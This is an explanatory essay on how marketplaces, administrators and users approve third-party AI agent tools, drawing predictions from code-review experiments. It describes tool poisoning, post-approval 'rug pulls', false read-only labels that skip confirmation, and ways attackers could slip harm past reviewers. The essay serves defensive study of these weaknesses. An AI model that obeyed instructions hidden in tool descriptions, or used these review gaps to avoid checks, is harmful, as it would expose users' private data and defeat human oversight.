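# Human review of third-party AI agent tools: what code review research predicts

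## Agent tool manifests and who approves them

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, often over many steps. The model itself only produces text, so it needs tools to search a mailbox, change a calendar entry or run a program. Many of these tools come from outside developers, who list them in marketplaces (any directory, registry or store where people find and install agent tools). Before an agent can use a tool, someone has to approve it, and they rely mostly on a short description of what it does.

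Researchers have only recently begun to study directly how often such a reader would catch a harmful tool. But software engineers have for decades used a similar process called code review, in which someone other than the author reads a proposed software change before the project accepts it. Researchers have measured what those reviewers find and what they miss. Their results suggest predictions about agent tools, which marketplace records and studies of people vetting such tools can then confirm or contradict. The comparison requires knowing who reads an agent tool and what that reader sees.

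### MCP, skills and plugins

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting agents to tools. A developer provides a server, a program that offers one or more tools. The user's application, called the client, gets the list of tools from the server and passes it to the model, which can then call the tools. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month by July 2026, a fourfold rise within the year.

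Where a server runs affects whether a reviewer can read its code. When Willison (2025) explained the protocol in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* in April 2025, servers were usually programs that people installed on their own computers, where a determined reader could open the files. A server can also run on the developer's machines, in which case the code stays with the developer. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* covers servers of this kind, which must have a public web address.

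The same marketplaces also distribute two other kinds of package, skills and plugins. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. A plugin is an installable package that may contain MCP connections, skills or both. Each comes with some form of tool manifest, which is the text and data that declare what a tool does (its name, description, inputs and risk labels). A skill's manifest is the instruction file itself.

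### One harmless manifest, field by field

Here is the manifest of an invented tool that searches a person's own notes.

```json
{
  "name": "search_notes",
  "title": "Search notes",
  "description": "Finds notes in the user's workspace that contain the given words and returns titles and links. Use when the user asks for a note.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": { "type": "string", "description": "Words to look for" },
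      "limit": { "type": "integer", "description": "Most results to return" }
    },
    "required": ["query"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": true,
    "destructiveHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The model calls a tool by its `name`. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a name should be unique within a server, but two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and the client has to tell them apart. The `title` is an optional display name for people.

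The two sentences in the `description` largely determine when `search_notes` runs, because MCP lets the model choose a tool by comparing the user's request with the text it has about each one. A person reads "Use when the user asks for a note" as information, but it works almost like an order to the model.

The `inputSchema` lists the inputs the tool may receive. Here they are search words, which are required, and a maximum number of results. Each input can have its own description, which the model also reads. A reviewer can check the tool's description against the schema. For example, a notes search doesn't need the whole conversation, and under OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* a tool may not request it.

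The remaining field, `annotations`, contains risk labels. Setting `readOnlyHint` to true declares that the tool changes nothing. For tools that do make changes, `destructiveHint` declares whether they can delete or overwrite things or only add them. It is irrelevant for read-only tools, though OpenAI asks developers to set it anyway. `openWorldHint` declares whether the tool reaches open-ended outside sources such as the web. If the developer omits the labels, the defaults assume the worst case, a tool that makes changes, may be destructive and reaches open-ended outside sources.

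Developers assign all of these labels themselves. A server can carry the read-only label and still delete files, so clients must treat labels as untrusted unless they trust the server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). During the original design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it could not trust. The designers decided to call every label a hint and let each client choose how much to rely on it. Anthropic explains that read-only tools in Claude can run without a confirmation for each call, depending on the settings. A false `readOnlyHint` could therefore remove the prompt where a user might have objected.

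The model often receives information about a tool that the user is not shown. It gets the tool's name, description and input schema. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also read server-wide instructions, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*. Willison noted that clients do not normally display tool descriptions to users, and in March 2026 the Model Context Protocol post reported that no client showed the risk labels in its approval prompts. Users can find more information in ChatGPT on each app's details page, where they can also switch individual tools on or off. ChatGPT also shows the discovered tools and their metadata to anyone who connects a server manually.

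### How a harmful tool gets past a reader

Tool poisoning means placing harmful instructions for the model in a tool's description. Willison, who credits the security company Invariant Labs with describing the problem, says the weakness arises because the model receives the description but the user normally never sees it. A marketplace reviewer with the full manifest open is better placed than the user because the reviewer can read the harmful instructions.

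A post-approval change is a change to a tool's description, code or remote content after someone has approved the tool. Most such changes are presumably ordinary maintenance, so a marketplace cannot simply forbid them. A malicious one is called a "rug pull", a term Willison took from an article by Elena Cross. He thought clients could prevent rug pulls by showing users the initial description and alerting them whenever it changed. At the time, some clients showed the description but did not alert users to changes. Such alerts would miss changes to code on a remote server, which can alter the tool's behaviour without changing the manifest.

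A manifest can also be false from the start, with a harmless-sounding description attached to a tool that does something else. Reading the manifest carefully won't reveal this, so someone has to run the tool or read its code, if the code is available.

### The marketplace reviewer's decision

Three people may each make a different decision before a tool can reach data it could harm. The marketplace reviewer decides whether the public can find the tool.

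Anthropic's directory lists "connectors", its word for MCP servers that plug into Claude; an undated copy of Anthropic's *Connectors and plugins* shows 1,227 of them. Under the rules in force in December 2026, Anthropic automatically scans each submitted connector for compliance with its policy and, by default, lists it with the label Community. It may then escalate some listings to a slower Verified review, in which people run a functional test of each tool. Developers cannot apply for this review; an automatic assessment selects listings that look highly useful to Claude users. This priority is defensible, since a popular tool can harm more people, but an obscure connector can stay in the directory without any person having examined it in depth.

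The criteria are the same for both labels. Anthropic rejects any single tool that can both read and write, and requires the developer to split it. Every tool needs a title and whichever of the two hints applies, and its description must match what it does. Without using the term, the criteria also prohibit tool poisoning. A description fails if it tells Claude to call software the user did not request, interferes with other tools, sends Claude elsewhere for instructions on how to behave, or contains hidden or encoded instructions.

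Anthropic now claims less for its Verified label than it once did. An older copy of its *Connector verification* described Verified connectors as reviewed "for quality and security". In the current text, Anthropic refers to quality and compatibility, states that verification "isn't a security audit", and warns that the developer controls the tools and can change them after review. The newer wording is more accurate, because a functional test establishes only that a tool does its advertised job, and a tool that also quietly does something else could pass.

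OpenAI requires more at submission. Publishers must verify their identity as individuals or businesses. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, they must then pass automated checks of the package, its skills and the tools on the connected server, and prove that they control the server's web domain. For a plugin with an MCP connection, they must also give a review team a working test account if the service requires sign-in, five cases in which the plugin should act, three in which it should not, and a video of it working. How much of this a person looks at is less certain than the list suggests, because OpenAI states only, in its page on remote servers, that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews".

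The larger shift is in what happens after approval. OpenAI used to review every change to the metadata. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer posting as jbrodriguez asked why a small edit to one tool description had not reached ChatGPT. The answer, signed Mark G., was that ChatGPT worked from a reviewed snapshot, so any change to descriptions, names, schemas or the list of tools needed a new draft, scan, review and publication. OpenAI had loosened the snapshot rule at least once before, for widgets (small interfaces that some apps display inside a chat), and by December 2026 it had dropped the rule for tool definitions too. It now scans each published server daily and handles changes as follows.

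| Change after publication | What happens now |
|---|---|
| New tool | Becomes available once it passes automated checks |
| Changed description, schema or risk label | Old definition stays live until the new one passes automated checks |
| Deleted tool | Disappears at the next scan |
| Server code, with the definition unchanged | Takes effect at once, with no scan or review |
| Plugin metadata or bundled skills | Needs a new package, with its own checks and review |

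When the checks flag a change, OpenAI holds it back, and the developer can fix it or appeal to the review team. So after publication the review team mainly sees tool changes that the scanner (software that inspects a tool automatically and reports suspected risks) has flagged and the developer disputes. This works well for correcting false alarms, but a harmful change that the scanner fails to flag goes live unreviewed, and a reviewer sees it only if a user later reports it. OpenAI keeps a copy of the tool definition but not the server code that implements it.

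Similarly, OpenAI's *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* announced that developers had to explain each risk label in writing before they could submit. OpenAI has since dropped that requirement from its guidelines and relies on automated review to find labels that do not fit.

### The company administrator's decision

Inside an organisation, an administrator decides which tools staff may use and what those tools may do. Anthropic's course for Claude administrators describes three steps before a member can use a connector: an owner of the account makes it available to the organisation, an owner includes it in a group's role, and the member connects their own account. The course recommends starting most groups on read-only access and having the person responsible for data risk approve any write access. The third step can now happen automatically. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization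 for MCP connectors* introduced a system in June 2026 in which an administrator authorises a connector once and users find it working at their first login.

Default settings shape this decision as much as any rule does. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, new plugins and apps generally start disabled on ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans, so an administrator has to enable them. On the Business plan, apps start enabled, and an administrator has to notice any that should be disabled. Administrators can change the availability of up to 25 plugins at once, which is convenient but does little to encourage close reading of each.

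Companies can also connect servers that are not listed in any directory. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) states that OpenAI does not vet or certify these servers and that the administrator is responsible for them. For plugins, the whitepaper recommends examining the commands that bundled servers start, the credentials they need, the network addresses they contact and any scripts that run automatically at set moments. A tool's description includes little of this information.

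The administrator of such a server is in one respect better equipped than the public directory's reviewers. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, approval freezes a snapshot of the tools, and later changes to their definitions don't take effect until an administrator reviews and publishes them. ChatGPT shows changes to existing actions as a diff, a marked comparison of old and new text, and leaves new actions switched off. It does not alert the administrator to pending changes, so the administrator has to remember to check for them.

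### The user's decision, twice

The user first decides at installation, usually with the least information of the three. Before someone connects a Community connector, Claude shows a reminder that Anthropic has not reviewed it in depth. ChatGPT makes anyone who adds a server by hand tick a box under a risk warning. If the tool needs access to an outside account, that service lists the permissions requested. This first decision matters more than it may seem to because, according to the Model Context Protocol post, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust and make no finer distinctions afterwards.

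The second decision comes during use, when the agent is about to call the tool. The Model Context Protocol specification says a human "should" always be able to refuse a call, and Willison urged developers to read that as a "must". Products have since made the prompt adjustable. Since June 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to choose whether connected apps ask always, before making changes, or only before important changes. Some apps also offer "Allow all actions", which removes the additional prompts. In Claude, an organisation can set each of a connector's write and delete tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". The trend is towards fewer prompts. Anthropic is making "Automatically approve" the default on Team plans in Claude Cowork, its product for delegating longer office tasks, while most new tasks on Enterprise plans still start with manual approval.

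When installing a tool, the user has to judge all of it from its name and a line or two of text. During use, the user judges one action with particular inputs and might notice a strange recipient or an unneeded file, but the approval prompt appears many times a day.

### Code review and the terms for measuring it

In code review, an author proposes a change, usually shown as a diff against the existing program. A reviewer reads it, may ask questions or demand corrections, and then accepts or rejects it. Reviewers look for many things, including clumsy design and bugs, but their ability to notice something dangerous is the part relevant to agent tools.

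Two numbers describe how well any reviewer, human or automatic, separates bad items from harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of bad items that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items flagged. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect detection rate. A third number, the base rate, describes the queue rather than the reviewer. It is the share of all submitted items that are bad.

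An invented example shows why the base rate matters. Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 tools, of which 200 are bad, a base rate of 2%. A reviewer with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% catches 160 bad tools and misses 40. The reviewer also flags 490 harmless tools, so about one flag in four is correct. Now suppose only 20 of the 10,000 are bad. The same reviewer catches 16, misses 4 and flags 499 harmless tools, so only about one flag in 32 is correct. Fewer bad tools get through, but nearly all the follow-up work goes into harmless tools.

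### How far a manifest resembles a code change

Manifest review is probably most similar to an open-source maintainer's review of a change from a stranger. In both cases, the text is short and the reviewer knows little about the author or the author's motives. The reviewer must approve or reject the submission after predicting, from reading alone, what will happen when the code or tool runs. Most submissions are presumably harmless, so both kinds of reviewer are looking for rare problems. Code review findings about attention, workload and rare defects should apply fairly well to manifests, since they concern the reviewer more than the material.

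Code has a fixed meaning, and a project can compile and test it before a person spends any time on it. A tool description is written in ordinary language, and its effect depends on the model that reads it, so a sentence that one model ignores may steer another. A tool's risk also depends on which other tools are used with it. Willison has named three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. According to the Model Context Protocol post, users routinely combine tools from several servers, so three tools that each look harmless can together provide all three capabilities, which a reviewer who reads one manifest at a time cannot see.

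Unlike a code reviewer, someone reviewing a tool on a remote server reads a description of the tool rather than the code that will run. MCP also allows the list of tools to vary with the permissions of the account that requests it, so a reviewer's test account may not show every tool. Reviewers often also lack the version history that a code project keeps, with its earlier states and a record of who changed what. MCP's tool definition has no version field, and a server's notice that its tools have changed does not list the differences, so anyone running a client or marketplace who wants a history has to keep their own copies. Version pinning, which allows only the exact version that was reviewed to run, is hard to apply to code on someone else's machine.

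Detection rates from code review could underestimate how often reviewers would catch a crude instruction to the model, since plain English in the middle of a short description may be easier to spot than a subtle flaw in a program. But the rates are almost certainly too high for a tool whose behaviour departs from its description, because code reviewers at least had the defective code in front of them.

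## Experiments with vulnerabilities planted in code under review

Researchers can measure a reviewer's detection rate only if they know which items are bad, and nobody has a complete list for ordinary projects. So they give developers code with known vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) and count who reports them. Edmundson and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2013, and a group centred on the University of Zurich later ran two larger ones. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) used a program for managing staff holidays, and *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) used one that registers new users of a website.

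### Thirty hired reviewers and seven vulnerabilities

Edmundson's team hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand for security problems. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three types. SQL injection lets an attacker insert commands into a query the program sends to its database. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor didn't intend.

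None of the 30 found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. In the Zurich holiday experiment by Braz and colleagues, participants' reported years of work as developers also did not significantly predict who found the flaw. Reviewing code often and thinking about vulnerabilities while writing one's own code were significant predictors. Of these two habits, the Zurich registration experiment confirmed only the second, and for only one of its two flaws. A marketplace would therefore learn little about a reviewer from the length of their career.

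Edmundson's team also found that developers who reported more real vulnerabilities tended to report more false ones. Perhaps people differ in how suspicious they have to be before they report something. Whatever the reason, a marketplace that hired the reviewers with the highest detection rates might also get those with the highest false alarm rates.

Braz and colleagues cite the 2013 study as evidence that it takes several reviewers to find a vulnerability, which can make manual review expensive and impractical. However, according to *SeRe* (2026), a paper on security-related code review, Thompson and Wagner found across 3,126 open-source projects that thorough review was associated with fewer vulnerabilities but the number of reviewers mattered little. Both findings can be true, because the value of a second reviewer depends on why the first one missed the vulnerability. A second reviewer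 helps if the first overlooked a line, but much less if both lack the same knowledge or are both looking for something other than vulnerabilities.

### Two flaws in a holiday program

For the holiday experiment, Braz and colleagues recruited developers through web forums, personal contacts and social media, telling them only that the research was about improving code review. The experiment had 146 valid participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each participant reviewed a change of about 140 lines of Java. The researchers had planted one of two vulnerabilities in the change, chosen at random, and an ordinary bug that helped check whether participants were making an effort.

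In one version, the program pasted an employee number from the user straight into a database query, a textbook SQL injection vulnerability. In the other, employees could buy extra days of holiday and the program did not reject negative numbers, so an employee who entered minus three days would receive money instead of paying it. Both flaws come from failing to check input and have much the same fix. But many developers can recognise SQL injection on sight because it is well known, while a reviewer reading the holiday calculation has to work out the attack themselves.

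After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming its type, and let anyone who had missed it look again.

| | SQL injection (80 reviewers) | Negative days (66 reviewers) | Everyone (146 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) | 66 (45%) |
| Found only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) | 20 (14%) |
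| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) | 60 (41%) |

The detection rate in the first review was about three times as high when the attack scenario was visible. The paper's phrase "seven times more likely" refers to a ratio of odds (the number who found the flaw divided by the number who missed it), which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of detection rates. The gap is large, and the two flaws have the same root cause, but the researchers tested only one flaw of each kind, so part of the gap may come from some other difference between the two.

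The effect of the warning is less certain because no group looked again without one. A quarter of the people who had missed their flaw found it on the second look, but some of that gain may come from the extra time. None of the seventy participants who had missed the ordinary bug in the first review reported it later, which suggests that rereading alone did little. But they may also have stopped caring about ordinary bugs once they knew the researchers were interested in security. Most of those who found the injection late said they had needed a reminder to think about security. A few had noticed it the first time but were not confident enough to report it.

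Of the 66 people whose code contained the negative-days flaw, 45 never found it, even though they had about 140 lines to search and the researchers had told them that a vulnerability was there. This is the most worrying result for tool approval, because marketplace reviewers never know for certain that there is a vulnerability to find.

Agent tools can be harmful in both of these ways. A description that openly tells the model to hide something from the user is like the injection, since a reader who has heard of tool poisoning should recognise it. Other manifests may contain only plausible sentences. For example, a notes search might request more of the conversation than it needs, and a reader would notice the harm only by asking what a malicious developer could do with the extra text. The experiment suggests that reviewers will miss most harms of this second kind.

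### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

The registration experiment measured the effect of instructions more cleanly, because Braz and colleagues randomly assigned their 150 participants to four groups before anyone saw the code. Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which contained two flaws. When a registration failed, the program could write the user's email address and password data to an error log. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can now break quickly.

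The researchers told all participants to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. They gave one group no further instructions. They told a second group that they were interested in security issues and gave it a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups received the same security instructions plus a checklist and were asked to work through every item. The longer checklist had 22 items, most of them irrelevant to this code, so that it would resemble a real, general-purpose list. The shorter one kept only the seven items that fitted the change and its planted flaws.

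| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instructions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Security instructions and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Security instructions and 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instructions raised the detection rate from 12% to 54%, averaged over the two flaws. This is a very large effect for a measure that costs a marketplace almost nothing. The eightfold increase that the paper highlights is again a ratio of odds. Even with the instructions, reviewers missed nearly half of the flaws, although the code was short and the researchers had just asked them to look for such flaws.

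The researchers found no statistically significant benefit from adding a checklist to the instructions. In groups of 41, three more people found the MD5 flaw with the tailored checklist than with instructions alone, and the rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 percentage points worse to 28 points better. A checklist is therefore unlikely to help as much as the instruction did, but the experiment can't rule out a smaller benefit that a marketplace might want.

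Reviewers who received only the security instructions did about as well as the two groups that also received a checklist. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) reports this result correctly, but other later accounts have cited the experiment as evidence that checklists help reviewers find security problems. The mistake is easy to make because both checklist groups did far better than the group without instructions.

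Reviewers' opinions of the checklist were a poor guide to its value. Of the 76 people who had one, 32 considered it helpful, and some said an item had prompted them to go back to a line. Others ignored the list or read it only after finishing. A reminder to check the algorithm did not help people who did not know that MD5 was weak. One participant looked at it and judged it a good choice.

Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) also found that instructions matter. In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, they showed freelance developers insecure code for storing passwords and asked half of them to consider security. The request significantly increased their awareness of security, although almost half of all participants still wanted to release the insecure code. The study had only 44 participants (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022, *Lessons Learned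 in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*), but the team had seen the same pattern when it asked people to write such code. In one of its laboratory studies, with 20 computer science students, none stored passwords securely unless asked to.

### Knowing about a flaw and still missing it

Reviewers sometimes miss vulnerabilities they know how to recognize. In the holiday experiment, 13 people found the SQL injection only after a warning that did not say what it was, so most of them must have had the knowledge already. A few participants did lack training. They had never heard of SQL injection, and telling them to concentrate would not have helped.

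The reviewers lacked a reason to use their security knowledge. Unless someone gives them another purpose, people usually read code to judge whether it works and is well written. One participant who missed the logging flaw admitted to "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Braz and Bacchelli (2022) found the same thing in a survey of developers. Only 9 mentioned security when asked what they focused on during code review, but when the researchers brought it up, 111 said they always considered it. Those 111 may have been sincere, and they would probably have scored well on a test about common vulnerabilities, so such a test would be a weak way to select reviewers.

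Even a reader who is thinking about security has to connect general knowledge with a particular line. For the injection this amounts to recognising a familiar shape. The negative-days flaw requires several steps: noticing that the number comes from the user, wondering what happens below zero, and following the calculation until the payment changes direction. Everyone in the experiment presumably knew that numbers can be negative. Ten of the people who missed the flaw blamed a lack of attention, and eight had taken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. (Across all participants, though, finding the bug did not significantly change the chance of finding the vulnerability.)

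Some reviewers also assume that someone else has dealt with the problem. In the registration experiment, one participant expected that the choice of algorithm "could be configured in another part of the software", and another assumed there would be a separate security assessment. People approving agent tools are probably prone to similar assumptions. A marketplace reviewer knows that a scanner has already checked the submission, and an administrator or user may take a tool's listing in the directory as proof that someone has examined it closely.

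### Mistakes rather than disguised harm

These experiments have a more basic limit than sample size. All the flaws were mistakes that a careless but honest developer might make, and nobody had tried to hide them. Braz and colleagues even chose flaws that a reviewer could find with a standard checklist, and confirmed before the experiment that two security engineers could find both flaws. A malicious developer would instead try different versions and submit the one that reviewers were least likely to question.

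For agent tools, these detection rates are probably closer to the upper limit than to the average, at least when attackers take some trouble. Crude instructions to the model may be easier to catch, but an attacker who knows this can avoid crude wording. That could help considerably, since reviewers in the holiday experiment found the recognisable flaw three times as often as the unfamiliar one, which nobody had disguised.

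An attacker can also reassure the reviewer, which none of the three experiments tested. The nearest evidence is *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), in which Serafini and colleagues had 76 participants write code with a version of ChatGPT manipulated to recommend MD5. Warnings did not overcome the participants' reliance on it. In the registration experiment, most people told to look for security problems noticed MD5. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but a warning seems to have less effect when a confident source recommends the unsafe choice. A manifest's description is also a kind of recommendation, written by the person the reviewer is supposed to doubt.

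The two Zurich experiments also could not measure a false alarm rate on clean code, because every participant reviewed code with at least one vulnerability. The instruction to look for security problems may have made participants better at telling bad code from good, or it may partly have made them report more of everything. Edmundson's finding that real and false reports rise together suggests that a marketplace should expect some of the second effect. Marketplace reviewers, unlike the participants, may also see a bad item only occasionally, after many harmless ones.

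Other features of the experiments could have raised or lowered the rates. Volunteers reviewed unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, and Braz and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more attentive in their own projects. But of the 522 people who opened the registration experiment, 357 left before the end, and those who stayed were probably more patient than average. It is somewhat reassuring that when Naiakshina and colleagues hired freelancers to write password-storage code, once for what looked like a regular job and once openly for research, the difference did not significantly affect the results. The unfamiliarity of the code matters less here than it would for predicting ordinary code review, since someone approving an agent tool has usually never seen its code before either.

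Direct replications from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. The closest recent work is on developers checking code that an AI wrote for them. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only 2 of 14 participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One noticed at once that any user could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns, and it named one the participant had not thought of. The other 12 either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. Fourteen people are too few to establish a rate, but their results look much like those of the uninstructed reviewers in the registration experiment. The second participant's success is one example of how much can depend on someone asking about security.

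### A prediction for manifest review

Someone choosing an agent tool naturally asks whether it is useful, and some marketplace procedures also emphasize usefulness. Anthropic's Verified review, for example, begins with listings that look highly useful and tests whether each tool works, although its criteria also prohibit hidden instructions. A reviewer who is thinking about usefulness is in roughly the same position as the participants who received no security instructions.

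Researchers could test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same manifests, most of them harmless and some with planted harmful content. One group would decide whether each manifest is useful and note any concerns, while the other would decide whether it is hostile. The code review experiments predict that the second group will flag a much larger share of the harmful manifests, at least twice as large where the harmful text has a recognisable form. The gain should be smaller where reviewers can find the harm only by thinking through how someone could misuse the tool, and most reviewers should still miss it. The second group should also flag more harmless manifests. The prediction would be wrong if both groups flagged similar shares of the harmful manifests. It would also be wrong if the hostility question raised the detection rate and the false alarm rate by the same amount, because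 reviewers would then be more suspicious but no better at telling harmful tools from harmless ones.

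## Experiments on reviewer attention, workload and rare defects

The same reviewer can catch a flaw in one review and miss it in another. The length of the code affects detection, and so can the position of the flaw and the comments other people have already left. Reviewers may also miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare. A marketplace can partly control most of these conditions, so it helps to know how much each one changes the detection rate.

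### Files at the top and bottom of the list

GitHub and similar tools list the files in a proposed change alphabetically. Bacchelli (2022) reports that in more than half of reviews, the reviewer began with the first file shown.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether the order of files affects what reviewers find. They gave 106 developers a change of five Java files, each about 50 lines long, with one defect in the first file and a different one in the last. For about half the participants, the first and last files were swapped. No participant knew in advance that defects had been planted.

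One defect was in a discount rule. The code left out customers at level 2, although the documented discount of 10% was for levels 2 to 4. The other was a missing `break`, the command that stops Java from continuing to the next case in a list of alternatives.

| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

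Only the difference for the discount rule was statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues report it as 64% lower odds of detection, which corresponds to a fall of about two-fifths in the detection rate. They suggest that position matters more when finding a defect takes reasoning. Reviewers had to compare the documentation with the code to find the discount error, whereas a missing `break` is a familiar pattern. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. For the missing `break`, the rough 95% confidence interval runs from detection being 10 percentage points worse in the first file to 28 points better, so its position could matter just as much.

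Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. After the researchers revealed the defects, 77 of the 106 said the position of the discount rule had not influenced whether they found it. Reviewers are probably poor judges of how closely they read the end of a submission.

In 219,476 GitHub pull requests (proposed changes), the same team also found that later files received fewer comments, even after allowing for file size and whether the file was a test. Fewer comments need not mean more missed defects. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) tried to measure missed defects across 182 projects. They counted a file as having had a hidden bug if the next change to it was a bug fix. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a hidden bug, rising to 61.5% in thirtieth position.

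That difference is small, and the measure behind it is crude because it labels more than half of all files as buggy. The effect of position is also hard to separate from the effect of size, because only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file. Position can evidently make a large difference to whether reviewers find a particular defect, but the project data give little reason to think it explains most missed defects.

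### The advice to keep reviews small and slow

Developers often hear that they should review code slowly, no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, and stop after about an hour. These figures come largely from SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that the data covered 2,500 reviews, which 50 developers at Cisco carried out over ten months using SmartBear's own tool. The idea of a limit is older. SmartBear's book, *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, traces formal reviews to Michael Fagan's 1976 study at IBM, which produced a procedure for reviewing up to 250 lines.

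The case for small reviews is based on defect density, the number of defects that reviewers find per 1,000 lines. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, density fell dramatically once a review exceeded 200 lines. The article refers readers to a book for the statistical methods.

The Cisco data have a clear advantage over an experiment because the developers were doing their real jobs on production code. But without a full list of the defects, nobody could calculate a detection rate. The density of defects found equals the detection rate multiplied by the density of defects present, and either factor could have been lower in large reviews.

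Suppose a 100-line change contains 5 defects and reviewers find 3, or 30 per 1,000 lines. A second change has 1,000 lines, but 800 of them are old, defect-free code moved to a new file. It contains 10 defects and reviewers find 6, or 6 per 1,000 lines. Reviewers found 60% of the defects in both changes, but the number found per 1,000 lines was 80% lower in the second.

The advice on speed and duration has similar problems. Ganssle, an engineer who reviewed the book, reports that Cisco's developers did best at about 300 lines an hour or less and that their effectiveness fell sharply after about an hour. Fast reviewers may have found fewer defects because they were careless or because their code had few to find. Even a reviewer who never tired would find fewer defects in the second hour, having found the easy ones in the first.

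Ganssle also mentions that reviewers found fewer defects when authors had written notes explaining their code before the review. Writing the notes may have led authors to find their own errors, or the notes may have reassured reviewers, who then looked less carefully. The data are consistent with both explanations. If the notes did reassure reviewers, tool descriptions could do the same.

### Thirty-one lines against several hundred

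Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, provide better evidence on the effect of change size because they knew which defects the code contained. They asked 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, to review three changes to a text editor. The first was small, with 31 displayed lines and 3 defects. Of the two large changes, one had 233 lines and 10 defects, and the other had 490 lines and 9 defects. On average, participants found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the large ones.

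Those percentages are for different defects, so Baum and colleagues also compared detection rates for a single type, a call that passes two values in the wrong order. In the small change, 38 of the 50 reviewers (76%) found the swapped values. The 490-line change had two defects of this type, and reviewers found them about half as often, with 19 (38%) finding one and 16 (32%) finding the other.

Tiredness probably doesn't explain the gap, even though everyone reviewed the small change first. Half the participants reviewed the 490-line change second and half reviewed it third, and both groups found the swapped values about equally often.

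Reading speed is harder to rule out. Participants spent about 16 seconds per line on the small change and 3 seconds per line on the 490-line one. They may have missed more defects in the larger change because they had more to keep in mind, or because they read faster. Participants who took longer found more defects, but they chose their own pace, and conscientious people may both read slowly and notice more.

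The advice to keep reviews small is probably right, although the experiment doesn't specifically support a limit of 200 or 400 lines. Rahman and colleagues found that pull requests of about ten files had fewer later bug fixes than smaller or larger ones, but their measure of hidden bugs is too crude to outweigh a controlled experiment. They also found that each additional file lowered the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%, which fits the idea that reviewers pay less attention to each part of a large change.

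Many agent tools have manifests closer in length to the small change, but a server with dozens of tools or a skill with a long instruction file is more like the large changes.

Baum's participants also sped up during the session, spending an average of 30 minutes on the first large review and 21 on the second. The average number of defects they found fell from 3.7 to 3.0. They may have been tired, or they may have wanted to finish. The researchers offered cash prizes in a draw open only to people who found more defects per hour than the median, which gave everyone some reason to hurry. Marketplace reviewers with a daily quota would have a similar incentive.

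### Holding several parts in mind

Reviewers can find some defects only by combining two distant pieces of code. To notice the swapped values, for example, a reviewer has to compare the call with the definition of what it calls. Baum and colleagues expected that finding such defects would depend on working memory, the short-term store people use while thinking. They measured it in 45 participants by asking them to remember letters while doing arithmetic.

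People with better working memory found somewhat more of these scattered defects (a rank correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match), but the correlation was practically zero for defects visible in one place. A marketplace therefore has little reason to select reviewers by memory test. The result also suggests that tools will be hard to judge when the risk comes from combining them. For example, if one tool reads private files and another can send messages out, a reviewer has to remember the first while reading the second to notice the risk.

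Putting related parts next to each other should make review easier. In an experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects an hour when related code was kept together and 7.0 when it was scattered, but the difference was not statistically significant. The team had wanted at least 60 participants and got 50, so the study could have missed a useful effect. Grouping related tools on a reviewer's screen would take little effort, which is reason enough to try it.

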